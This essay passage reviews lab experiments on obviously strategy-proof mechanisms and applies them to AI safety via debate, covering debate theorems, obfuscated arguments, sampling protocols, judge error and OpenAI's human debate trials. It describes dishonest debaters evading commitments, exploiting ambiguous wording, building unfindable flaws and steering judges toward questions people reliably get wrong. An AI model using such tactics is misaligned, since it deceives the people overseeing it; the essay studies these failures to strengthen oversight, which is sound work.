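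The third pair had no bidding. Four people divided four money prizes worth between $0 and $1.25, in an order set by random priority scores. In the OSP version, each person picked from the remaining prizes when her turn came. In the other version, everybody submitted a ranking of all four prizes and a computer picked for them.

For the auctions, the table gives the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is how far the price was from what it would have been if everyone had bid honestly. For the prizes, it gives the share of games that would have ended differently if everyone had played the dominant strategy.

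| Pair | Rounds | Strategy-proof only | OSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price and clock auctions | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| The same with a hidden X | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Ranking prizes and picking in turn | 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| | 6–10 | 29% | 7% |

The auction errors are large. Even in the later rounds, the average price error in the sealed-bid version was bigger than the roughly $4 profit the winner of the ordinary auction would make with honest bidding.

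The prize results are more surprising, because people only had to put four sums of money in order, yet 29% of the rankings contained a mistake. The most common mistake was to swap the top two prizes, perhaps because people with low priority scores thought the best prize would be gone. Li later repeated the two games with 404 people, a single round and prizes of up to $15. The ranking game ended in the wrong outcome 40% of the time, compared with 8% for the game in which people took turns. A third of the rankings were wrong, and the people who submitted them lost $2.30 on average. Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin found a similar failure rate, 37%, in their version of the ranking game.

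Li also considered whether people might simply make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. Economists model this with quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone errs at random but makes costly errors less often. In Li's simulations, the standard version of this model predicts larger errors in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid one, but people made larger errors in the sealed-bid auction.

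### Watching a clock without using it

The clock auction in Li's experiment differed from the sealed-bid auction in several ways. Bidders decided while the price was rising, they watched it rise, and they could see how many rivals were still in. Only the first difference makes the auction obviously strategy-proof (OSP). Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in a 2022 experiment that Zhang discusses at length.

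A follow-up experiment repeated Li's two auctions and added versions in between. In the passive clock version, people submit sealed bids and then watch a clock climb, with each bidder dropping out automatically at the price she bid. Nobody can act while the clock runs, so the incentives are the same as in the sealed-bid auction. In another version, people choose when to drop out as the clock climbs but can't see when their rivals leave.

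The passive clock removed about half of the difference in bidding errors between the sealed-bid auction and Li's clock auction. Letting people decide live removed another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when rivals dropped out removed almost 40%, although this information is useless to a bidder who already knows what the prize is worth to her.

This fits poorly with Li's theory, because the one change that makes the auction OSP had the smallest effect. But the percentages leave out the first three rounds. In the first round, people bid more accurately on a live clock than in any of the sealed-bid versions, including the passive clock, which they had not yet seen run. This early advantage matters for procedures that people use only once. Familiarity might explain the advantage, since many people have seen an auction with rising prices, and the live clocks had no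 such advantage in the version with a hidden X.

Watching the clock seems to have kept people from getting into the habit of overbidding. In every version of the auction, most people started by bidding too little. In the plain sealed-bid version, they then began bidding too much, until about 40% of bids were more than €1 above value. That figure stayed below 20% in every other version.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch also tested which models of decision-making best fit the bids. In every version with a clock, including the passive one, people bid as if they were deciding at each rising price whether to continue. They seemed to weigh all possible bids at once only in the plain sealed-bid auction.

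This fits Zhang's idea that the clock prompts people to compare neighbouring bids, but people may also have learned from seeing how their earlier bids turned out. The passive clock began to help about one round later than the live clock did. This delay fits either explanation, because a bidder submits her first sealed bid before she sees any clock.

The effect of seeing rivals drop out fits neither Li's theory nor Zhang's, but it has appeared elsewhere. In 2009, Kagel and Levin compared auctions for several identical units and found that people bid closer to their true values when they could see others drop out, even though honest bidding was no longer a dominant strategy in that version.

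### Dividing 20 units between two people

Auctions are a convenient test of OSP, but they are only one kind of mechanism. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) paired up 160 people at Texas A&M University and asked each pair to divide 20 units of a good. Each person had an ideal amount and earned less the further her share was from it, as when two teaching assistants split 20 hours of tutoring and neither wants too much or too little.

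All four versions of the game were designed to produce the same division. If both people want 10 or more, or both want 10 or less, they get 10 each. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets that amount and the other gets the rest. For example, if their ideals are 17 and 5, they get 15 and 5.

In the basic version, both people report an ideal amount at the same time, and honesty is a dominant strategy. In the second, one person reports first and the other sees her report before answering. In the third, which is OSP, both people start with 10 units and say which way they want to move. If one wants more and the other less, the division shifts by one unit at a time until one of them stops it. The fourth has the same rules as the first, except that while people are choosing, each can see the other's cursor and what she would get if neither cursor moved.

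| Version | Pairs reaching the intended division | When the ideals were 16 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report at once | 49% | 27% |
| One reports after the other | 54% | 42% |
| One unit at a time (OSP) | 44% | 20% |
| Both report at once, with live feedback | 74% | 58% |

In the right-hand column, 16 and 4 add up to 20, so both people could have had exactly what they wanted just by asking for it.

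People chose correctly more often at each step of the OSP version, but it did no better than the basic one because they had to make several correct choices in a row. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will get seven in a row right only about 70% of the time.

Brown and colleagues also found that mistakes do less harm in the basic version. Suppose one person wants 5 units and reports 5, and the other wants 17. The second person will get 15 if she reports any number from 15 up, so a careless exaggeration does no harm. In the step-by-step version, the same pair gets 5 and 15 only if both keep going for five steps and the first person then stops.

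Live feedback helped far more than the obviously strategy-proof (OSP) design, although it left the incentives unchanged. People's cursor positions predicted their final reports well, so each person could see roughly what the other would do and choose the best response to that, without having to think about every report the other might make.

This comparison has limitations. Only 24 people played the version with feedback. The OSP sessions took place in June 2021 and all the others in October 2017. Participants also knew each other's ideal amounts, which made it easier to guess what the other person would report, so the basic version may have been less demanding than usual.

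### Trading along a line

An experiment at the University of Osaka gave Li's theory more support. Chernulich and colleagues gave five people one object each and let them trade. The objects had a fixed order, like work shifts arranged by time of day, and each person had a favourite and liked other objects less the further they were from it.

The study compared two trading rules. In top trading cycles, people point to the owner of the object they want most and trade whenever they form a loop. In the Crawler, people move along the line by swapping with a neighbour who wants to go the other way. Each rule had a static version, in which people submitted a full ranking, and a gradual version, in which they made choices during the trading. All four versions are strategy-proof, but only the gradual Crawler is obviously strategy-proof (OSP).

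Ten groups of five played 20 rounds of each version. The trading problems were the same throughout, and honest play by everyone would have led to the same solution in all four versions. Efficiency in the table is the total value people got from their final objects, as a share of what honest play would have given them.

| Version | Efficiency | First choice honest | Every choice honest |
|---|---|---|---|
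| Gradual Crawler (OSP) | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| Static Crawler | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Gradual top trading cycles | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Static top trading cycles | 86% | 69% | 66% |

Making the trading gradual helped with the Crawler but not with top trading cycles, so splitting a decision into steps is not enough on its own. The difference may be how safe each step is. In the gradual Crawler, a person who moves towards her favourite never risks ending up with something worse than what she already holds. In gradual top trading cycles, somebody else may take her second choice while she holds out for her favourite.

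Feedback can't easily explain the result. People in both gradual versions learned when somebody else had taken the object they wanted, yet one version did best and the other worst. Nagel and Saitto's complexity measure doesn't explain it either, since it gives both gradual versions a score of 5 and both static versions a score of 15.

The efficiency result is less secure than it appears in the table. Chernulich and colleagues ran only two sessions of each version, and the gap between the gradual Crawler and static top trading cycles was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for people in the same session influencing one another. The honesty figures are also hard to compare. An honest first choice in the gradual Crawler meant choosing the right direction from at most three options, while in the other versions it meant picking one's favourite from the whole set. On the stricter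 measure, which counts every choice, static top trading cycles scored slightly higher.

### Choosing one object at a time

Designers have more options if step-by-step choices can help even when they aren't entirely safe. Bó and Hakimov tested this in a 2024 experiment that Zhang also reviews. In their format, called pick-an-object, each person chooses from a menu but may later lose her pick to somebody else and have to choose again from a shorter menu. Because she can lose a pick, the format is not OSP.

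When people took objects in order of priority, as in Li's prize game, 72% played honestly if they submitted a ranking, 75% if they used pick-an-object, and 98% if they played the OSP version, where they kept whatever they took. The jump from 75% to 98% is some of the best evidence for Li's theory. With top trading cycles, the figures were 56%, 67% and 77%. In a version of top trading cycles that has no OSP form, pick-an-object raised honest play from 35% to 55%.

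People were more honest in the OSP versions than under pick-an-object, but they didn't get better objects. Many of the remaining mistakes under pick-an-object were probably harmless, such as passing over an object the person would have lost anyway.

Bó and Hakimov found a similar effect in school choice in 2020, when they let students apply to one university at a time and learn whether it had rejected them before applying to the next. Students followed the straightforward strategy more often than when they submitted a full ranking, even though that strategy is not dominant in the step-by-step version. The final assignments were also stable more often. Bó and Hakimov attributed most of the improvement to students learning during the round that departing from the straightforward strategy had failed.

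### Difficult cases without an opponent

In most of these experiments, people have to think about what others will do. They might make mistakes because other people are hard to predict, or because they struggle to reason case by case about anything unknown. Experiments with a single decision-maker can separate these two causes.

In one of these, which Zhang describes, Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card and told them it was worth $2. Each person named the lowest price she would accept for it. The experimenters then drew a price at random, and if it was at least as high as hers, she sold the card at the random price. Her best answer is $2, for much the same reason that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction. If she asks for $3, she may miss an offer of $2.50, and if she asks for $1, she may have to sell for $1.50. Although they had no rivals and knew exactly what the card was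 worth, five people in six named the wrong price on their first attempt.

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) asked whether uncertainty is part of the problem. They used a task in which a buyer makes an offer for a company without knowing its value. Suppose the company is equally likely to be worth £20 or £120 to its owner, who will accept any offer that covers its value. It is worth 50% more to the buyer. An offer of £20 succeeds only when the company is worth £20 to its owner and £30 to her, so she gains £10 half the time, or £5 on average. An offer of £120 always succeeds. Half the time she gets a company worth £180 to her and gains £60, and half the time she gets one worth £30 and loses £90. She loses £15 on average, so she should offer £20.

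The task can also be set up without uncertainty. The buyer now faces two companies, one of each value, and makes a single offer that goes to both. She still has to consider the same two cases, and the arithmetic is the same except that she adds the results instead of averaging them. People did better in this version. Brown and colleagues write that removing uncertainty seems to make choices more rational even when everything else stays equal. So people have trouble with contingent reasoning partly because they don't know which case is true, and not only because they have to work through several cases.

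Other experiments have also found that people struggle to reason through hypothetical situations. Li cites several earlier ones, including one about voting, and Niederle and Vespa reviewed the experiments on such failures of contingent reasoning in 2023. According to Chernulich and colleagues, Katuščák and Kittsteiner found in 2025 that people report more honestly when a mechanism makes contingent reasoning easier.

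This may help explain why live feedback worked so well when people were dividing 20 units. Someone who can see the other person's likely report has one case to consider instead of twenty-one. It explains the passive clock less easily, because the bidder must still bid before she knows anything about her rivals.

### Why the format matters

Economists agree that mechanisms with the same incentives can produce very different behaviour, but they disagree about why. Zhang tries to resolve this by listing fourteen comparisons from these and other experiments. For each one, Zhang records whether the change made the mechanism OSP and whether it made people more likely to compare neighbouring options.

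Changes that both made a game OSP and made the comparison more noticeable mostly produced the largest gains, as in Li's experiment, but we can't tell from them which of the two mattered. Where only OSP changed, the gain was 23 percentage points when people took objects in order of priority and 10 points with top trading cycles, but small and not significant in auctions. Where only the comparison became more noticeable, the gain was large for the passive clock and for top trading cycles, but just 3 points when people took objects in order of priority. The version of the 20-unit game in which people moved one unit at a time made both changes, but pairs reached the intended division no more often.

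Neither theory explains all of this evidence, but both are probably partly right. Li's theory does best where people in the OSP version only have to take the best thing on offer. Zhang's theory accounts for gains in mechanisms that are not OSP, but in most of those cases people also received more feedback, so they may have been learning from experience. Zhang has proposed a new experiment that would compare two auctions for several identical units. Neither is OSP, but bidders in one answer a separate question about each unit, so OSP could not explain any difference in behaviour.

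## What the proofs about debate assume

The people in those experiments were players who knew what they wanted but often failed to find a way to get it. In debate, the players are the two AI systems, and the human only answers questions. A proof about debate therefore has to make assumptions about what the debaters can work out and how good the human's answers are. Since 2018, theorists have greatly weakened the assumptions about the debaters but have done much less about those concerning the human's answers.

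### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The first theorem about debate, published by Irving and colleagues in 2018, assumes a weak judge and two debaters who can compute anything. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice, the first debater, says there are 78,499. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob, the second debater, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, she is making a false claim about a single number, for instance that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check her addition and whether that one number is prime.

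If both debaters play as well as possible, debates of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge with one adviser could settle only questions whose answers are quick to check, such as how to fill in a Sudoku.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he has to count the primes himself. He can easily do that below a million, but no computer could do it for all the numbers with up to a hundred digits. Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy because they didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. For real systems, they hoped that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training gets close to such an equilibrium. They added that debaters who only come close to equilibrium might behave differently.

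### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when Bob's computing power is limited. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard parts, and the honest debater can't find which part is false.

One of their examples also uses primes. Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob can run a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. To say which one, he would have to factor the number, and the RSA encryption system relies on nobody being able to do that. If he guesses, Alice divides his chosen range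 into ten smaller ranges, and he has to guess again.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she can easily build the argument without knowing. Both debaters can be certain that the argument contains a flaw, but neither can show the judge where it is. The 2018 theorem is still true, but it relies on a winning strategy that Bob can't carry out.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write down every step. The paper describes a task as a set of instructions in ordinary language, some of which require human judgement. In its example, a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and run a statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw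 is clear requires judgement. Alice carries out the instructions and records each step, Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the human checks only that step.

If a task of this kind takes T steps, the honest debater can provably win with work roughly proportional to T (formally, T log T), even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human answers the same number of questions however large T is.

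The proofs assume that debaters can predict what a person would say at every step that calls for judgement, because real people see only the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. The proofs also assume that the whole argument exists in a form that people could check and is short enough to write down. To defend a large piece of software, a debater would have to document how and why every part of it works.

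People also disagree with one another, so the 2023 paper includes a second version of the protocol in which the human's answers are random. Alice states a probability at each step, for example that three quarters of raters would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the organisers ask a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters. Small errors can add up over a long argument, so the theorem covers only tasks where shifting every probability by at most one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K points.

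The number of raters is constant in that it doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it isn't small. With the published protocol's constants and K equal to 1, a single disputed step requires about 20 million answers. Tighter analysis could surely reduce this, and nobody is proposing to hire 20 million raters. But "a constant amount of human judgement" only describes how the number of answers grows, so a developer can learn little from it about how many are needed.

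Random answers are also different from wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this line of work treats human judgements as defining what is correct. If 90% of raters would overlook a real flaw in a study, the correct record in this model shows 10% of raters objecting, and Alice wins by predicting that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible in many ways, but leave open whether debate can still work when the judgement oracle, the function that stands in for the human, answers some questions wrongly.

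### Putting probabilities on the parts

Writing everything out loses the main advantage of the 2018 design, in which debaters skip most of the argument and go straight to the disputed part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) restores this advantage. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. In the last round, the human's answer settles who was right.

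In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that he has no idea which. Each of Alice's ten claims then has a 90% chance of being true, although her overall claim is certainly false. Suppose she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and the next round reveals the truth. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. She could gain on average only if she knew which range contains the factor.

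Alice also earns points when Bob contradicts himself between rounds, and the stakes rise with each round. If Bob's first estimates are misleading, an honest Alice may lose points early, but she can win back more once he has to either have his estimates checked against the human's answer or contradict himself. For this to work, her argument must be stable, so that small errors in the probabilities of the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. If every part's probability is off by at most ε, the chance of getting the whole claim wrong must be at most ρ times ε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it approve false claims.

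The theorem concerns a Stackelberg game in which Alice commits to a strategy first. For any strategy she picks, Bob has a reply that is not much more complex and keeps her average payoff roughly proportional to how often she is right. The proof constructs this reply by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction. The proof shows only that a good reply exists, and training has to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

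The guarantee is also an average over questions. If the conditions hold with an error parameter of 1%, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions at equilibrium, but the rest could include the ones that matter most. The paper's first version, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who then joined as authors, found and corrected the mistake.

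### Sampling the evidence

Those three and Brown-Cohen also designed the newest protocol, from October 2026, which handles the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 600 papers, and Alice says 400 support the claim and 200 don't.

If the claim is false, at most 300 papers really support it, so at least 100 of Alice's 400 are mislabelled. If Bob picks one of the 400 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false label.

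Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the claim. A single false label among the 50 would overturn her conclusion, so a random pick might catch her only one time in 50. The protocol doesn't allow arguments this sensitive to error. If Bob shows that Alice's argument exceeds an agreed limit on sensitivity, she loses at once.

Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice divides the current claim into parts and labels each part true or false. If her labels don't imply the answer she has given, she loses.
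2. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is. If the figure is above the limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, and the next round is about that part.

After d rounds the remaining question is simple enough for the human to answer directly, and Alice wins if her label matches the answer.

Sensitivity has an exact definition, which computer scientists call fractional block sensitivity. Give each part i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that

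Σ tᵢ ≥ 1, summing over the parts in B,

for every set B of labels whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. With 400 supporting papers out of 600, any set that overturns the majority includes at least 100 of the 400, so a weight of 1/100 on each is enough, and the total is 4. If Alice's answer is false, her false labels must form one of these sets. They therefore carry a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. If Bob picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight, he finds a false label at least one time in ρ.

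Over d rounds, Bob follows a trail of false labels to the end with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and 293 repetitions raise his chance of catching a false answer at least once to 99%. By comparison, if Alice divided every claim into 600 parts, checking all the final questions would mean answering 216 million of them. With ten rounds, though, Bob needs roughly a million repetitions to have a fair chance.

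When every part of an argument has to be true, as in a mathematical proof, the sensitivity equals the number of parts. Alice's argument that none of the ten ranges contains a factor is of this kind, so its sensitivity is 10. With a limit of 4, she would lose in the first round. An honest Alice who used the same argument about a number that really was prime would also lose in the first round, so she would have to find a less sensitive argument.

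Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each question separately, and Bob's instructions don't depend on how Alice plays. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

### Why a cleverer protocol wouldn't need far fewer questions

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions the human must be asked. The bound assumes that every step of the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, that all the final questions differ, and that asking the human is the only way to learn what they think. Under these assumptions, any method that gets the answer right with probability 1 − ε, whichever answer is true, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4, three rounds (d = 3) and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63 questions.

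The proof starts from a world in which Alice's claim is true. When the sensitivity is high, there is always a group of final questions that the checker, meaning Bob and the judge together, rarely asks, but whose answers would make the claim false if they were all reversed. If those answers are reversed, the checker will probably see exactly what it saw before, so it can't tell the two worlds apart without asking more questions.

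The bound counts both the questions put to a real human and those Bob answers by predicting what the human would say. If the debaters wrote out the whole argument, the human could be asked just one question, but Bob would have to go through all 216 million himself.

A protocol could do better if it used some knowledge of how the human's answers relate to one another. Classical proof systems get this knowledge from a program's code, but no such code is available for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI system, with no opponent, is enough in two situations. In the first, the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the human's answers were wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity. In the second, the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, though it is hard to think of human opinions that do.

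### How much the judge has to read

Human effort can also be measured by how much of the debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be very little. Suppose Alice writes down the result of each step in a calculation with a million elementary steps, and Bob names the step that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob named, and three more to see Alice's result and the two values that went into it. For a calculation of s steps, the total is log₂ s + 3 bits.

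Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the judge must read about 20 bits of the debate for an input of a million bits. This is close to the minimum, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. Harder problems can need a multiple of this. If checking the debate in full would take n² steps, their method needs 43 bits for the same input.

Nearly all of these bits are an address, so a judge who reads 23 bits makes only one very simple judgement, about whether one logical step follows from two others. In this paper the debaters are again all-powerful and the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when some of the steps are questions about human values.

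### Is honesty obviously the best strategy?

This section applies the economist Shengwu Li's test of obvious dominance, which none of these papers uses. A strategy passes if, from the point where any other strategy first departs from it, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the other strategy's best. The analysis counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and assumes for now that the human is always right.

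Suppose that, in the protocol with the 600 papers, Alice's claim is true and she can find an argument for it that is stable enough. If she labels every part correctly at every round, she passes both checks, and whichever part Bob picks has a correct label, so she wins whatever he does. Honesty is dominant because it always earns her 1 and no lie can earn her more. A lie might also win if Bob is unlucky, but Alice can choose honesty without predicting what he will do.

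In the 2023 protocol with fixed human answers, the same is true of Bob. He speaks last and can see Alice's complete record. If the record contains an error, he is certain to win by pointing to it, and otherwise he loses whatever he does.

Bob's position is weaker when he has to sample. Li and colleagues describe honest play as dominant for both debaters, but for Bob this is true only in a looser sense than economists use. Suppose Alice always puts her false labels on the first 100 papers in the list. Sampling catches her one time in four, while always picking the first paper catches her every time, so sampling isn't the best reply to every strategy Alice might use. Li and colleagues prove that when her answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, however she plays. With enough repetitions, that minimum probability gets close to 1, so no other strategy can do much better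 than sampling.

The minimum doesn't apply when Alice's answer is true and she has only mislabelled a paper or two. Bob would probably miss those papers by sampling, though he would win at once if he happened to know which they were. Missing them does the overseer no harm, since the answer is right, but this is another case where sampling isn't Bob's best strategy.

Bob's strategy is not obviously dominant, even with a perfect judge. In the worst case, all 293 labels he picks are correct and he loses, whereas a wild guess could win. More repetitions make this case rarer but never impossible, so the protocol as a whole is not obviously strategy-proof (OSP). Bob has this problem because he doesn't know which labels are false. With unlimited computing power, he would know and could point to one.

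### When the judge can be wrong

Real judges make mistakes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who judged debates between other people were right 84% of the time. The proofs don't account for such mistakes, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) has to list sufficiently reliable human input as a separate assumption.

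Suppose the human could be wrong about any final question. Alice's worst outcome from honesty is now a loss, because Bob may pick a part that the human gets wrong, while her best outcome from lying is a win. Honesty is therefore no longer obviously dominant, even if the human makes only one mistake in a million.

This failure is partly due to the test itself. Shengwu Li's comparison depends on which outcomes are possible, regardless of how likely they are, so any game with a small chance of bad luck at the end tends to fail. A clock auction would fail too if the equipment had a one-in-a-million chance of charging the winner the wrong price.

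Ordinary dominance compares honesty and lying against the same behaviour by Bob, and whether honesty remains dominant depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. Suppose the human has the same 2% chance of error on every question, independently of everything else. Alice then wins 98% of the time if her label on the final part is correct and 2% of the time if it is false. No strategy can do better than 98%, and honesty achieves that whichever part Bob picks, so honesty is still dominant if we average over the human's errors. It also meets a weaker version of obvious dominance that compares chances of winning instead of single outcomes.

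Now suppose the judge's mistakes are tied to particular questions. One of the 600 papers supports the claim, but its abstract is so badly written that any human judge would say it doesn't. If Bob picks that paper, an honest Alice loses. If she had labelled it as unsupportive, she would have won, and she would still have had a majority, with 399 papers labelled as supportive. Honesty is therefore no longer dominant, even in the ordinary sense, because a small lie does better when Bob picks that paper.

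One such paper has little effect on the final answer. But suppose judges would misread 100 of the 400. If Alice labels every paper the way a judge would, only 300 count as supporting the claim, which isn't a majority. It is then safest for her to give the wrong answer to the original question and defend it with labels that no judge will dispute. In the oracle model she has made no mistake, because the judge's answers are true by definition.

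Low sensitivity protects the conclusion from individual errors, because the conclusion doesn't depend on any one part. If 400 of 600 papers support it, they are still a majority after 99 errors. But low sensitivity doesn't protect Alice, who loses a run if the human gives a single wrong answer at the end of it.

Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the organisers reject Alice's answer if she loses any of the 293 runs that Bob needs, and the human is wrong 1% of the time. They would then reject a true answer from an honest Alice about 95% of the time. They could instead reject her answer only if she loses too many runs. That should work if the errors are random and the organisers know roughly how common they are, but not if Bob can find questions that people reliably get wrong and keep steering the debate towards them.

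*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is unusual in including human error in its model from the start. A person checks one AI system's claim piece by piece, accepts it after enough checks pass, and rejects it as soon as one fails. The theorems depend on the probability that a false claim passes each check and the probability that the person carries out the check wrongly. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim may have only a 67% chance of surviving 20 checks, even if the AI system answers every question well. The protocol's users have to supply both probabilities, which nobody has measured for most real tasks.

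### Obvious strategies that nobody can compute

A strategy can pass Shengwu Li's test and still be impossible to find, as with a winning strategy in chess. This matters for oversight in cases like the obfuscated argument about the 600-digit number. With a perfect judge, Bob's obviously dominant strategy is to pick the range that contains the factor, and to do the same each time Alice divides that range. Even his worst outcome is a win, but he would have to factor the number to know which range to pick.

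Computer scientists' theorems about efficient debate limit the honest debater's work, while economists' notion of obvious dominance concerns whether that debater has to think about what others might do. The 2018 design gives the truthful side a strategy that always wins but may be impossible to compute. Sampling gives Bob a strategy he can compute, but it sometimes loses. The 2023 protocol with fixed human answers gives both debaters a strategy that they can compute and that always wins, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

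## How people perform as debaters and judges

Those winning strategies depend on the judge recognizing a false step once someone points to it. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that debaters who understood a question thoroughly could still lose to opponents defending a wrong answer.

### The OpenAI trials

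Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need understanding more than calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One expert defended the right answer, another defended a wrong one, and a non-expert judge had up to ten minutes to read the exchange and choose. The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

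At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of whatever they liked. The team planned to collect verdicts from online crowdworkers but worried that they would rush, so it switched to smart, motivated judges. These judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

Dishonest debaters did well by refusing to commit themselves. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand, and asked a new question. After a few turns like this, judges struggled to remember which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. The honest debater then had to spend the debate attacking that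 framework, which seemed to work less well than offering a better one.

The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters write a short argument at the same time, so neither can set the terms alone. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This made evasion harder, but each argument had to fit into 250 characters, and dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous wording. In one debate, air escapes from a hollow iceberg floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air inside it, or only the ice. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow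 if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest one attacked by picking the meaning that made that step true.

To stop this, the team added cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the answer. The copy has to say what "the iceberg" means without knowing which step the debater will attack. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the claim that the water spills over. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction.

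Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so the human debaters needed a substitute for copying. When an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer, and replayed the debate from there. This works only if both debaters cooperate in good faith. Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination seemed to help, but they support this with worked examples rather than accuracy figures. They then ran into the obfuscated arguments problem.

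Barnes and colleagues were also unsure what to tell the judge. If a debate ended because nobody was still contesting an objection, she was to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid, but they were fairly sure this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding, however weak. How much weight the judge should give an objection therefore depends on when debaters choose to object, which depends on how much weight they expect her to give it. Even a judge with no stake in the outcome would have to reason about the debaters' strategies and expectations, which is the burden that Börgers and Li's strategically simple mechanisms are meant to remove.

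### Debates about short stories

Most of the next experiments used multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories, which judges can rarely answer from general knowledge. The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read a story of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers.

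Workers' accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the story and the writers' chosen quotations, and 68–72% with the story, quotations and arguments. The ranges reflect the different ways the researchers picked the wrong answer. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although right and wrong arguments were about equally long.

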